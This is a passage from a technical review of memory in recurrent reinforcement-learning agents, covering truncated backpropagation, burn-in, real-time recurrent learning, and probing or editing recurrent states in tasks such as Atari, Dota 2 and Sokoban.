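In another set of runs, Wang and colleagues moved the key and door every 500 steps without resetting the memory or telling the agent. RSM opened 9.4 doors per new room on average, the GRU 1.6, and Memo and the full-history transformer less than one each. RSM opened at least one door in only 34% of the new rooms, and the other agents that carried a memory of the old room did so in at most 15%. RSM without its summary, which remembers nothing from more than 32 steps ago, found a door in 72% of the new rooms but could not reliably return to it.

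An outdated memory was therefore worse than none for finding the first door. Wang and colleagues suggest that what the agent retains from the old room biases its search, though they did not identify which information does so. In the Endless T-Maze, by contrast, a new cue signals each change, and the agent encounters such changes throughout training. In the dark room, the agent must infer from a failed search that the key has moved, which never happened in training. A gated network can discard old content, but training does not teach it when to do so if that content never becomes outdated.

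The result was milder in MazeRunner, where the maze changed every 1,000 steps but the scrambling of the controls stayed the same, so part of the memory remained useful. On the fourth maze, RSM reached 23.0 goals per 500 steps and the GRU 16.1. RSM without its summary reached 17.9, so the GRU's longer memory gave it no advantage there.

### Other memories and what they cost

A recurrent memory takes very little storage. The GRU's 768 numbers take 3.1 kilobytes, and an LSTM of the same size would take 6.1 because it also carries a cell state. The full-history transformer adds about 6 kilobytes at every step, or some 5 gigabytes after a day at ten decisions per second. Its computation per decision also grows. Over 4,000 steps, it makes about eight million comparisons with past steps in each layer. RSM compares each step with at most 40 stored entries, for a total of at most 160,000 comparisons.

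Researchers have looked for recurrent memories that work better without needing more computation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*, Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp replaced the GRU in the POBAX agent with a unitary network, the kind that beat LSTMs on the copy task, whose state is a vector of complex numbers. On RockSample, in which a rover checks the quality of scattered rocks with an unreliable sensor, the unitary networks earned about twice as much reward as the GRU. One variant, which chooses its recurrent step according to the current observation, did much better than the GRU at controlling a simulated walking robot. In a T-maze of 75 steps, the unitary networks and the GRU finished with about the same performance.

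With 128 units and 128 inputs, the basic unitary network has about 33,800 weights, nearly all of them connecting the inputs to the state, while a GRU has about 98,700. But the unitary network's state consisted of 128 complex numbers, or 256 real ones, making it twice as large as the GRU's. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the larger state from that of the complex recurrence.

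Some of the gains may be smaller than they look. The largest, up to five times the GRU's return, came on the version of Crafter with a hidden inventory, where Bhethanabhotla and colleagues could not reproduce the scores Tao and colleagues had reported. Bhethanabhotla's group also tuned their own networks but took the GRU's settings from POBAX, and they averaged over five runs, compared with 30 in POBAX. Their variant that adapts its recurrent step failed completely on Crafter, which they attribute to insufficient tuning.

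ELMUR, the transformer with memory slots that Cherepanov and colleagues tested in corridors of a million steps, also has a fixed-size memory. It has been compared with an LSTM on 48 POPGym tasks, where both learned to imitate demonstrations. The table gives the sum of the average returns on the tasks.

| Agent | 33 memory puzzles | 15 reactive tasks | All 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMUR | 1.2 | 9.2 | 10.4 |
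| LSTM | −0.2 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| Decision Transformer, which sees a window of recent steps | −3.5 | 9.3 | 5.8 |
| Network without memory | −11.9 | 5.1 | −6.8 |

ELMUR outscored the LSTM by 0.03 per task on a scale from −1 to 1. The LSTM outscored the network without memory by about 0.33 per task. It also did better than the Decision Transformer, entirely because of the puzzles. ELMUR has an advantage in a million-step corridor, but only a small one on a broad set of shorter tasks.

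The difference between ELMUR and the other agents was larger on robot tasks with camera images, although Cherepanov and colleagues did not report LSTM results for these tasks. On a delayed-reversal task, ELMUR succeeded in 78% of trials and the next best agent in 42%. When the robot had to remember a colour, ELMUR succeeded in 89% of trials with three possible colours but only 19% with five. In the T-maze, ELMUR took 6.8 milliseconds per decision and the Decision Transformer took 10.7, even though ELMUR has more weights (2.1 million against 1.8 million). ELMUR attends to a short window and a fixed number of slots, so its time per decision does not increase with episode length.

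Speed is also the main argument for controlling robots with an xLSTM, the redesigned LSTM with exponential gates and a matrix memory. In *A Large Recurrent Action Model*, Schmied, Adler and colleagues (2024) note that large action models, which learn many tasks from recorded data, mostly use transformers and respond too slowly for real-time control. They built such a model around an xLSTM, so computation grows in proportion to episode length. On 432 tasks from six domains, it compared favourably with transformers in performance and speed.

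The xLSTM learned from recorded data, as ELMUR and the LSTM did on POPGym, so none of them had to learn from its own rewards that a cue was worth storing. LSTM agents fail to learn this in long T-mazes, and a good score after imitation doesn't show that the newer memory models would succeed.

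## Training long-running game agents on short segments

A video game can last thousands of steps, but training usually sends the error back through a hundred or fewer to save time and memory. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, timed an LSTM agent that learned from screen images. One backward pass took 18 milliseconds over a single step, 77 over 10 steps and 205 over 30. Designers therefore train agents on short segments of each game. Most segments begin in the middle of a game, so the designers also have to choose the network's starting recurrent state.

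### Atari games with blanked screens

Hausknecht and Stone started from the Deep Q-Network (DQN), an agent that plays Atari games from the screen. DQN estimates each action's total future reward, called its Q-value, and picks the action with the highest. Its input is the last four screens, which show which way a ball is moving but contain no information about anything older. Hausknecht and Stone replaced one layer of the network with an LSTM of the same size and gave the new network, the Deep Recurrent Q-Network (DRQN), a single screen per step.

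Both agents keep past games in a replay memory and draw training examples from it at random. For the DRQN, Hausknecht and Stone drew ten-step segments from random points and set the LSTM's state to zero at the start of each. They also tried training on whole games in order, carrying the state forward. The two methods performed similarly, so they kept the random segments, although they noted that resetting the state makes it harder to learn anything that spans more than one segment.

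Hausknecht and Stone blanked each screen with probability 0.5. In Pong, a player needs at least two visible screens to work out the ball's velocity. Fewer than two are visible in 31% of four-screen stretches but only 1% of ten-screen stretches, so Hausknecht and Stone compared the DRQN with a DQN that received the last ten screens. On Pong's scale of −21 to 21, the DRQN scored 12.1 and the DQN −9.9.

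Across ten games with blanked screens, the DRQN had a statistically significant lead only in Pong, and in Beam Rider it scored 618 against the DQN's 1,686. Hausknecht and Stone concluded that an LSTM is a workable alternative to stacking screens but has no systematic advantage over it. However, when both agents learned from complete screens and then played with blanked ones, the DRQN kept more of its original score. These experiments tested memory over only a few steps, because ten screens nearly always contain what the player needs.

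### Stale states and burn-in

In *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues (2019) studied which LSTM state a replayed segment should start from. In their agent, Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN (R2D2), many copies play in parallel and add their experience to a shared replay memory. A separate learner draws 80-step sequences from this memory and updates the weights. The weights have usually changed many times between when a copy plays a sequence and when the learner draws it.

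Starting every training segment with the recurrent state set to zero is simple, but this rarely matches play, where the state normally contains information about earlier events by the middle of a game. A network trained this way learns to act on what it can gather within the segment.

The alternative is to save the recurrent state with the experience and start from that. But the saved state comes from old weights, and the current network may represent the same past differently. Suppose the old network kept a cue in its first cell, and training has since moved the cue to the second. The current network then reads the second cell, which is empty in the saved state, and the learner adjusts the weights to suit a state the current network would never produce. Kapturowski and colleagues call this recurrent state staleness.

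Their remedy, called burn-in, runs the current network over the first 20 or 40 steps of a sequence without training on them. The learner then computes the loss only on the remaining steps, by which time the network has rebuilt part of its state with its current weights.

Burn-in repairs more of the error in the starting cell content when the cells forget quickly, because the error fades at the same rate as stored content. With a forget gate at 0.9, 1.5% of the error remains after 40 steps. With 0.99, 67% remains, so a long-lasting memory stays stale. If burn-in starts from zeros, a cue that appeared 100 steps earlier is missing.

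Kapturowski and colleagues measured how far staleness changed the network's Q-values and found the largest errors when sequences started from an all-zero state. Burn-in alone reduced the errors mainly near the start of the sequence, but it still improved scores. Starting from saved states reduced the errors more and improved scores more consistently. R2D2 uses saved states and burn-in together, which gave the most reliable results.

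They also limited the trained agents' memory at test time to a certain number of recent steps. They did this in Ms. Pac-Man and in a 3D water maze, where the agent has to find a hidden platform and return to it. Scores fell gradually as the memory got shorter, so the agents were using information from well before the current screen. Agents trained from saved states lost more than agents trained from zeros. With full memory, the agents trained from saved states did better in the water maze, but not in Ms. Pac-Man. Starting from zeros had apparently taught the network to rely less on its memory, which lowered the score only where the task required remembering.

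R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on a standard set of 57 Atari games and exceeded human-level scores on 52 of them. In most of these games, a few successive screens show nearly everything relevant, yet a version of R2D2 without the LSTM did much worse. Kapturowski and colleagues suggest that recurrent training also helps the network learn better representations of the screen. A high score is therefore weak evidence of memory. Similarly, in Tao and colleagues' experiments with walking robots, recurrent agents outscored memoryless ones that saw the full state.

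Stale states also occur without a large replay memory. PPO trains only on recent experience, but it makes several updates on each batch, and after the first update the saved states no longer match the weights. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) describes an agent that can recompute the states before each pass over the data.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five players, each controlling a character called a hero. A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, the agent that beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. Its network has about 159 million weights, 84% of them in a single LSTM layer with 4,096 cells. A separate copy of the network, with its own recurrent state of 8,192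 numbers, controls each hero on the team.

OpenAI Five learned by playing against itself, using PPO and truncated backpropagation through time over segments of 16 steps. The game runs at 30 frames per second and the agent acts on every fourth frame, so it makes 7.5 decisions per second.

| Span | Steps | Time in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Segment through which the error travels back | 16 | 2.1 seconds |
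| Piece of a match sent to the learner at once | 256 | 34 seconds |
| Reward horizon before the final extension | 1,350 | 3 minutes |
| Longest reward horizons tested | 2,700–5,400 | 6–12 minutes |
| Typical match | 20,000 | 45 minutes |

A match contains about 1,250 training segments. The reward horizon is how far ahead the agent counts rewards before discounting makes them negligible. When Berner and colleagues continued training a skilled agent with longer horizons, its win rate increased with the horizon up to the longest they tried, though the gains became smaller.

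An agent can learn from rewards that are minutes away, even though the error travels back only two seconds, because it also learns to predict its future reward. At the end of each segment of a match, this prediction replaces the rewards that come later. If an action leads to a position with a higher predicted reward, the agent receives credit for it without waiting for the match to end. As the predictions improve, information about distant rewards spreads back to earlier positions. This process assigns credit to actions but gives the network much less guidance about which observations to store, because that guidance has to pass back through the recurrent state, where training cuts it off after 16 steps.

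OpenAI Five also won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, or 99% if the 3,140 games that human players abandoned are excluded. This record shows that an LSTM trained on two-second segments can reach champion level in a long game with hidden information, but not how much the agent's success depended on memories older than two seconds. Each observation contained about 16,000 values, so the agent could see a great deal without remembering anything. Berner and colleagues varied the batch size, data freshness and reward horizon, but not the memory, and they acknowledge that they set many details without full ablations (tests that remove one component at a time).

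Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, hypothesized that the LSTM's memory was one of the few mechanisms that could keep the agent's actions consistent over longer periods. They tested this by reading predictions from the recurrent state. Shortening the memory at test time, as Kapturowski and colleagues did with R2D2, would have tested the agent's dependence on it more directly.

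### What crosses a segment boundary

In play, the state at the end of one segment is the state at the start of the next. A cell with its forget gate at 1 can carry a value across all 1,250 boundaries of a match. The error stops at each boundary, so it can teach the network to store a cue only if the cue and its use fall in the same segment. With consecutive segments of length $L$ and a delay of $k$ steps between cue and use, the chance of this is

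$$\frac{L-k}{L} \quad \text{for } k < L$$

and zero for longer delays. With 16-step segments, training catches half of the delays of eight steps and none of those of 16 or more. With R2D2's 80 steps, it catches half of the delays of 40 steps. For this reason, *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids* (2024) considers it unlikely that a network will learn dependencies longer than its segments.

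A network can still learn some longer memories indirectly, because gates that learn to hold a value for ten steps may hold it for longer. This effect is limited, because a gate value of 0.98 works well within a 16-step segment but leaves only 5% of the content after 150 steps, which is 20 seconds of Dota 2.

Learning to predict future reward can also train the network to store information early. If the agent sees a strong enemy approaching and then loses sight of it, remembering the enemy improves the reward predictions over the next few steps, so the prediction error can train the network to store it. In the T-maze, remembering the sign does not improve these predictions, because the goal is worth the same on the north side as on the south side.

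When the corridor is longer than a training segment, the policy can still learn from the reward at the junction to use any trace of the sign that the gates happened to store. That trace may be enough for one bit, since Wang, He and Jin's untrained recurrent networks retained cues over hundreds of steps.

Li, Huang and Duan (2026), in *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?*, separated the benefit of having a memory from the benefit of sending the error through it. They trained policies to fly a simulated quadrotor along a path, using a simulator that the error could also travel through. One version read the same stored values as the full version, but the error could not change what it stored. When the quadrotor's velocity was hidden, this version's final tracking error was 34% higher than the full version's, while that of a policy with no memory was 107% higher. Having the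 memory without training what went into it closed about two-thirds of the gap between no memory and the full version. When the policy could observe the velocity exactly, cutting the error path changed the result by at most 0.3%.

These policies were transformers and their episodes lasted only 32 steps, so the proportions may differ for an LSTM that must remember a cue for thousands of steps. The size of the gradient along each path did not predict how much cutting that path would hurt, and Li, Huang and Duan recommend using short training runs to choose where to truncate.

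Truncation also affects the start and end of a segment differently. Schiller and Müller (2026) point out in *Truncated backpropagation through time induces a two-sided gradient turnpike property* that missing past inputs distort the recurrent state, while missing future steps remove error signals that should have flowed back. They propose computing gradients over a longer window and updating the weights with only the contributions from its interior. The unused steps at the beginning act much like burn-in, and those at the end supply later error signals. They prove that the error in the gradient falls exponentially with distance from both ends of the window, assuming that the influence of one state on later states also fades exponentially. The window therefore has to be long compared with the network's memory. For a cell that holds a cue with a gate value of 0.999, hundreds of extra steps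 would still leave a large error.

### Carrying the gradient forward

Real-time recurrent learning needs no segments. Alongside its state, the network carries a table of sensitivities, which record how much each state value would change if each weight changed slightly. At every step, it updates this table $S_t$ as

$$S_t = J_t S_{t-1} + I_t$$

where $J_t$ describes how the new state depends on the old one and $I_t$ is the direct effect of the weights at the current step. Zucchet and Orvieto's formula for the sensitivity of a single linear unit is an example with one weight. When the network makes an error at step $t$, multiplying $S_t$ by the slope of the loss gives a gradient that covers the entire past. *Convergence Analysis of Real-time Recurrent Learning (RTRL)* (2025) proves that the method converges for a class of recurrent networks, whereas truncation only approximates the true gradient,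 possibly with a large error.

An ordinary LSTM with 128 cells and 64 inputs has 98,816 weights and 256 state values. The table has one entry for each pair of weight and state value, or about 25 million in total. Updating it directly takes about 6.5 billion multiplications per step. The table for each OpenAI Five hero would have about a trillion entries.

Irie, Gopalakrishnan and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Exploring the Promise and Limits of Real-Time Recurrent Learning*, avoided this problem with a simplified LSTM called the eLSTM. Each cell's gate and candidate depend on the new input and that cell's own content, but not on other cells. A weight that feeds one cell therefore affects only that cell's content, which shrinks the table to roughly the number of weights. Because the design ties the input gate to the forget gate, the eLSTM loses the standard LSTM's ability to count.

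The experiment compared two versions of the same agent, one trained with truncated gradients and one with full gradients. Both carried their state from segment to segment and updated their weights equally often. They were tested on two 3D tasks. In the first, episodes last about 100 steps, and the agent must remember an object and then choose a different one. The second is a water maze with episodes of about 1,000 steps. The table gives average scores over three training runs.

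| Segment length | Object task, truncated | Object task, full | Water maze, truncated | Water maze, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.5 | 61.8 | 15.8 | 40.2 |
| 50 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 44.5 | 52.3 |
| 100 | 61.7 | 62.2 | 45.6 | 54.8 |

Full gradients helped most with very short segments. On the object task, segments of 50 steps were enough. In the water maze, full gradients were still nine points ahead at 100 steps, with a standard deviation of four to five points across runs. With 50-step segments, the agent with truncated gradients reached 85% of the full-gradient score, even though episodes were twenty times as long. Some of that score may not require a long memory, but Irie and colleagues did not report results for a memoryless agent, which would settle this.

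The type of cell made nearly as much difference. With truncated gradients and a segment length of 100, a standard LSTM scored 37.6 in the water maze and the eLSTM scored 45.6. Irie and colleagues also tested the method on Atari and other games, and concluded that only the water maze really needed full gradients and that truncation with a long enough segment was enough for the others.

The method is also hard to extend to deeper networks. Stacking two eLSTM layers lets cells in the second layer depend on many cells in the first, which brings back the original computational requirements. Any trainable layer below the LSTM also needs its own sensitivities. Irie and colleagues therefore used truncated gradients to train the image-processing layers, then froze them for the water maze comparison.

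Later work uses other networks with separate units. *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, White and colleagues, 2024) introduced recurrent trace units, each of which feeds back only into itself. In its experiments, they outperformed other recurrent networks on several partially observable tasks with less computation. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (Farr, Reddi and colleagues, 2026) used them in agents that learn from each step once and then discard it, so truncated backpropagation in these agents can reach back only one step.

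In the main test, the agent sees a cue with two possible values and has to reproduce it after a delay. With one-step truncation, GRU agents and trace-unit agents earned almost no reward once the delay exceeded 16 steps. With full gradients, the trace-unit agents stayed near the maximum reward up to 48 steps and declined at 64. The trace-unit agents had the same recurrent design in both cases, so the difference came from the gradient. But 48 steps is still short compared with the T-mazes that other agents have learned.

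Full gradients also become stale, because the weights change while the agent runs but the sensitivity table still contains contributions computed with old weights. Farr and colleagues measured this error by comparing the table with one recomputed from the current weights. The error grew as the task required longer memory, and it was larger for the algorithm that took larger learning steps. Correcting for recent weight changes reduced the error, and at the longest delay the agent also seemed to learn faster and more steadily.

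Real-time recurrent learning is attractive for robots and vehicles because it lets them keep learning during operation. *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL* (2026) describes a controller that first imitates demonstrations and then adapts online, using either this method or an approximation that needs less computation.

### Segments in recent systems

Most recent agents still carry the network's state from one segment to the next but cut the gradient between them. In *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy on demonstrations and saved a network state for each one. At each update, they loaded the state, ran the network over the next few steps, adjusted the weights, and saved the final state for the next segment. They stopped the gradient at segment boundaries and reset the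 state only at the start of a new demonstration. For tasks that required precise timing, such as crossing a passage 6 to 9 seconds after a brief cue, they passed the gradient back through the whole history.

*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes training on segments together with the memory each one started from. *Decision Titan* (2026) describes an agent that learns from recorded games and avoids stale starting states by processing each episode in chunks, in order from the beginning. The agent's memory passes from one chunk to the next, but the error is not propagated back between chunks. Every chunk in an update therefore starts from memory produced by the current weights, though longer episodes require more computation.

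Linear recurrent networks can be trained without segments because a computer can process their steps in parallel. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses them to train on whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The recurrent part has a much smaller learning rate than the rest of the network, because even a tiny change in its weights can alter the state increasingly as the history grows.

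Wang and colleagues' Recurrent Summary Memory normally learns by sending the error back through its successive summaries. When they stopped the error at every segment boundary on the POPGym counting task, the summary kept most of its benefit. This result is plausible for counting because the agent must answer questions about only four kinds of card throughout the episode, so a card it has just seen usually matters again within a few steps. A cue that matters only once, long after its segment has ended, would be a harder test of stopping the error at boundaries.

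## Probes and controls: what the recurrent state contains

An agent can score well for reasons unrelated to memory, as R2D2 did on Atari games that show nearly everything on the screen. So researchers also record the recurrent state while the agent acts, check what information they can read from it, and test whether changing it changes the agent's behaviour.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple model that predicts some quantity from a network's internal values. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an LSTM's state contains the number of steps since the episode began. She freezes the trained network, runs it on many episodes, and records the hidden state $h_t$ at each step along with the true step number $y_t$. She then finds the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise

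$$\sum_t \big(y_t - w^\top h_t - b\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The last term keeps the weights small, which makes this a ridge regression. Finally, she tests the probe on new episodes and calculates

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat y_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar y)^2}$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar y$ is the average step number. Perfect predictions give 1, always predicting the average gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative value.

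A high $R^2$ does not prove that the policy uses the probed quantity. For example, in the hand-built LSTM cell that solves the T-maze, the output gate is $\sigma(-30)$ in the corridor, so the hidden state is about $\pm 7 \times 10^{-14}$, depending on the sign the agent saw. Many probes first rescale every input to the same variance. Such a probe would read the sign from the hidden state without error, even though the policy treats both values as 0 and walks east. Without the rescaling, the probe would detect nothing in the hidden state, although the cell state contains the sign the whole time.

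The probe itself may also have learned the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested probes that identify parts of speech from the internal values of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. As a control, they gave each word a random label from the same set of 45. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can only memorise them word by word. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference, which they call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. Because the hidden-layer probe can memorise random labels so well, its part-of-speech score provides little evidence about what ELMo represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for inspecting neural networks, describes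 the same control.

Linear probes can miss information that a network stores nonlinearly. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) checked for this in GRU agents trained by reward, where linear probes had left 106 gaps in recovering the task's hidden state. With a small nonlinear network as the probe, 103 of the gaps remained, and 102 remained when the probe's data came from a different policy. A probe fitted in one condition can also fail in another because the network encodes the same information differently, so *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) also fits a separate probe to each condition it compares.

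### Information about the belief state

A belief state is enough for acting optimally, but training on reward does not explicitly require an agent to learn one. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst tested whether agents learn one anyway. They trained Q-learning agents with five kinds of gated network, including the LSTM, on tasks where they could calculate or approximate the correct belief. They then estimated the mutual information between the belief and the hidden state, which is how many bits of uncertainty about one are removed by knowing the other. Unlike a linear probe, this measure covers relationships of any form, so it includes information that the policy may be unable to use.

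Mutual information and reward rose together during training. Their linear correlation ranged from 0.53 to 0.82 across the T-mazes and a task in which the agent climbs a mountain using only noisy altitude readings. The LSTM was among the weakest networks on both measures in most tasks. In the 50-step T-maze, no network reached the maximum reward with less than 5 bits of mutual information.

Most of those bits concern the agent's position. This maze has 51 positions and two possible goals, so an agent on the best path passes through 102 equally likely states, and identifying the state takes $\log_2 102 = 6.67$ bits. Position accounts for 5.67 bits and the goal for one. A network that tracked its position perfectly but forgot the sign would still exceed 5 bits and have to guess at the junction. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, more than position alone accounts for, so their states did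 contain the sign. But a rise from 2 to 5 bits could come entirely from counting steps. The agent can walk down a corridor without that count but needs it to predict its discounted reward, which grows as the junction gets closer.

Lambrechts and colleagues also added variables that wandered at random and had no effect on the reward. During training, the hidden state's information about these variables fell while its information about the useful ones rose. Both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. With four irrelevant variables in the T-maze, the GRU's state still contained more bits about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them. A large amount of decodable information is therefore weak evidence that the agent needs it.

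The correlations do not show that better beliefs cause better play, since longer training could improve both. The results extend somewhat beyond the agents' own behaviour. When the agents took random actions, information about the belief still rose during training, but it was lower the more random the actions were. In larger worlds, LSTM agents also store more than a few hidden variables. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) found that agents without vision build implicit maps of unfamiliar surroundings in their memory.

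### Counting time

*Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues, 2019) studied a task in which an agent controls its gaze on a screen and must reproduce a time interval. A red flash starts an interval of 10 to 100 frames and a yellow flash ends it. The agent must then wait the same number of frames before looking at a target. An LSTM agent with 128 cells learned this almost perfectly and also reproduced intervals it had not seen in training.

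Deverett and colleagues summarised the cell state by its first principal component, the direction in which the 128 values varied most. This component rose steadily after the red flash and fell after the yellow one, returning to its starting level once the same interval had passed again. LSTM cells are suited to this kind of counting up and down.

An agent with no memory also learned the task, though more slowly and less precisely. After the red flash, it moved its gaze along a fixed path, so its gaze position showed how much time had passed. After the yellow flash, it switched to another path that led to the target. The agent stored information in its gaze position, much as a robot can mark a cue by holding its arm differently. A good score on a timing task therefore does not prove that an agent has an internal clock.

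The LSTM's clock did not depend on training the LSTM's weights either. An agent that kept its LSTM's random initial weights and trained only the other layers learned as well as the standard agent. A recurrent state changes as it takes in inputs, so even without training, its value depends on how long the network has been running.

### The clock audit

Most memory tests are not about timing, but their episodes usually have a time limit. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) examined whether this limit can make a recurrent agent appear to benefit from remembering what it has seen.

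The task comes from XLand-MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. On a grid of 7 by 7 squares, the agent must pick up a red ball and ignore a green key. It sees only the 5 by 5 squares in front of it, so the ball is often out of sight. An episode lasts at most 32 steps, and picking up the ball at step $t$ earns

$$1 - 0.9\,\frac{t}{32}$$

The LSTM agent had 32 cells and 11,367 weights. The memory-free agent had the same input layers but no LSTM, which left it with 2,919 weights. Reveron-Fonseca trained 30 of each, with matching random seeds. On test maps, the LSTM agents succeeded in 84.0% of episodes and the memory-free agents in 58.9%. The LSTM agent did better for 29 seeds and tied for one. By the usual standard, this is a clear advantage for memory.

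But the LSTM agent also had nearly four times as many weights, and it could count steps. To separate these differences, Reveron-Fonseca trained new agents for 300,000 steps instead of 200,000. Some received the elapsed fraction of the episode as an extra input. For one group, he reset the LSTM's state to zero before every step, in both training and testing. He measured success on 64 new maps, which he kept sealed until he had decided how to analyze the results.

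| Agent | Weights | Given the time | Training runs | Success on new maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 11,367 | no | 20 | 95.0% |
| Large memory-free network | 11,399 | yes | 20 | 91.7% |
| LSTM, state erased at every step | 11,495 | yes | 10 | 91.5% |
| Small memory-free network | 2,951 | yes | 10 | 90.7% |
| Memory-free network with the last four observations | 11,381 | yes | 10 | 74.2% |
| LSTM, state erased at every step | 11,367 | no | 20 | 67.0% |
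| Large memory-free network | 11,401 | no | 10 | 65.1% |
| Small memory-free network | 2,919 | no | 10 | 61.9% |

Every agent without a way to tell the time scored between 62% and 67%. Adding the time as an input raised the large memory-free network's score by 27 points and the small one's by 29. On the ten seeds shared by all agents, the LSTM led the small network by 34 points. Network size accounted for 9% of this gap and access to the time for 78%, leaving 13% for anything else the LSTM did. The LSTM led the large network with the time input by 3.3 points (95% interval 0.9 to 6.0). Before the runs, Reveron-Fonseca had set 15 points as the smallest lead that would support a claim about memory.

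The agent that saw its last four observations did worse than the one that saw only the current observation, even though both were given the time. Extra inputs can make a network harder to train, so this result reflects training difficulty more than the value of a short memory.

Reveron-Fonseca attributes the effect of time to the value estimates that guide training. Picking up the ball is worth 0.94 at step 2 and 0.16 at step 30. A network that cannot distinguish these steps has to give the same view the same value, and the error distorts the updates to the policy. But the time input also fed the part of the network that chose the actions, so the agent may instead have followed a timetable, such as turning on the spot for the first few steps and then walking. Giving the time only to the value estimate would separate these explanations.

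He also probed the LSTM for the step number and compared the result with several references.

| What the probe reads | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Trained LSTM's state | 0.84 |
| The same LSTM before training | 0.52 |
| State of the trained LSTM that he erased at every step | 0.04 |
| Trained LSTM's state, with shuffled step numbers | −0.10 |
| Current observation | −0.19 |

More than half of the 0.84 was present before training, which fits the success of Deverett and colleagues' random LSTM. Training raised the figure in 19 of the 20 runs. The state contains a clock, and a clock alone can recover 24 of the 28 points that an LSTM loses when its state is erased at every step. The ordinary LSTM therefore probably relies on its clock, but the agents with erased states were trained separately and may have reached their scores in a different way. A direct test would be to shift the step count inside a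 trained LSTM's state and see whether its behaviour changes.

The audit covers one task, one learning algorithm, small networks and episodes of at most 32 steps, with a reward that falls with time. Reveron-Fonseca did not test a reward that ignores time, and he expects the effect to depend on episode length and how training handles the time limit. He planned but did not run a fully observable version of the task, and he added some of the agents after seeing earlier results. The audit therefore does not show how much of the LSTM's advantage on other benchmarks comes from tracking elapsed time.

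### Editing a plan in the state

Researchers can also edit the recurrent state and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted. The most detailed experiments of this kind use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Because the whole board is visible, the agent has no hidden facts to remember and can use its state to plan.

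The agent, called DRC, has three convolutional LSTM layers. Each layer has 32 cells for each square of the board, which take input from that square and its neighbours. The network runs all three layers three times before each move.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would next push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe read only the 32 cell values at one square. These probes did far better than probes that read the board itself, so the network had already computed much of what is needed to predict its moves.

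To change the agent's plan, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weight vector for a chosen direction to the cell state at the relevant square. They built levels with a short and a long route and edited the state to favour the long one. When they edited the agent's own path, it took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer edited, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors of similar size. Edits to a box's path succeeded in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors. Success rates varied a lot between random vectors, which is a reason to try several.

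Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on standard hard levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They found that a probe's ability to read a quantity from the state was a poor guide to whether the agent used that quantity. For each edit, they made the smallest change to the state that raised a probe's output to a set level. The table compares how well each probe predicted (F1 score, where 100 is perfect) with how often its edit changed the agent's action accordingly.

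| Quantity | Prediction score | Edits that changed the action |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move from a square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will move from a square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The box directions clearly helped drive the agent's behavior. The success rate for editing them rises to 82.5% if an edit counts as successful when at least one of the three other directions works, because the agent tended to ignore edits that would leave a box stuck. The next box was about as easy to predict as the agent's own direction, but editing either had little effect.

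The two studies disagree about how easily edits can redirect the agent's own path. Bush and colleagues nearly always succeeded, but they used simpler levels and edited many squares over a whole episode, blocking the short route as well as marking the long one. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, so the rest of the plan still contradicted the edit.

The agent also appears to use its state to work on its plan. It sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the decoded plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments. Making the agent wait six steps first removed about 75% of the early circles. A recurrent network can therefore help even when nothing is hidden from the agent, by giving it more computation before it acts. This may be one reason recurrent agents sometimes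 outscore memoryless ones that see everything.

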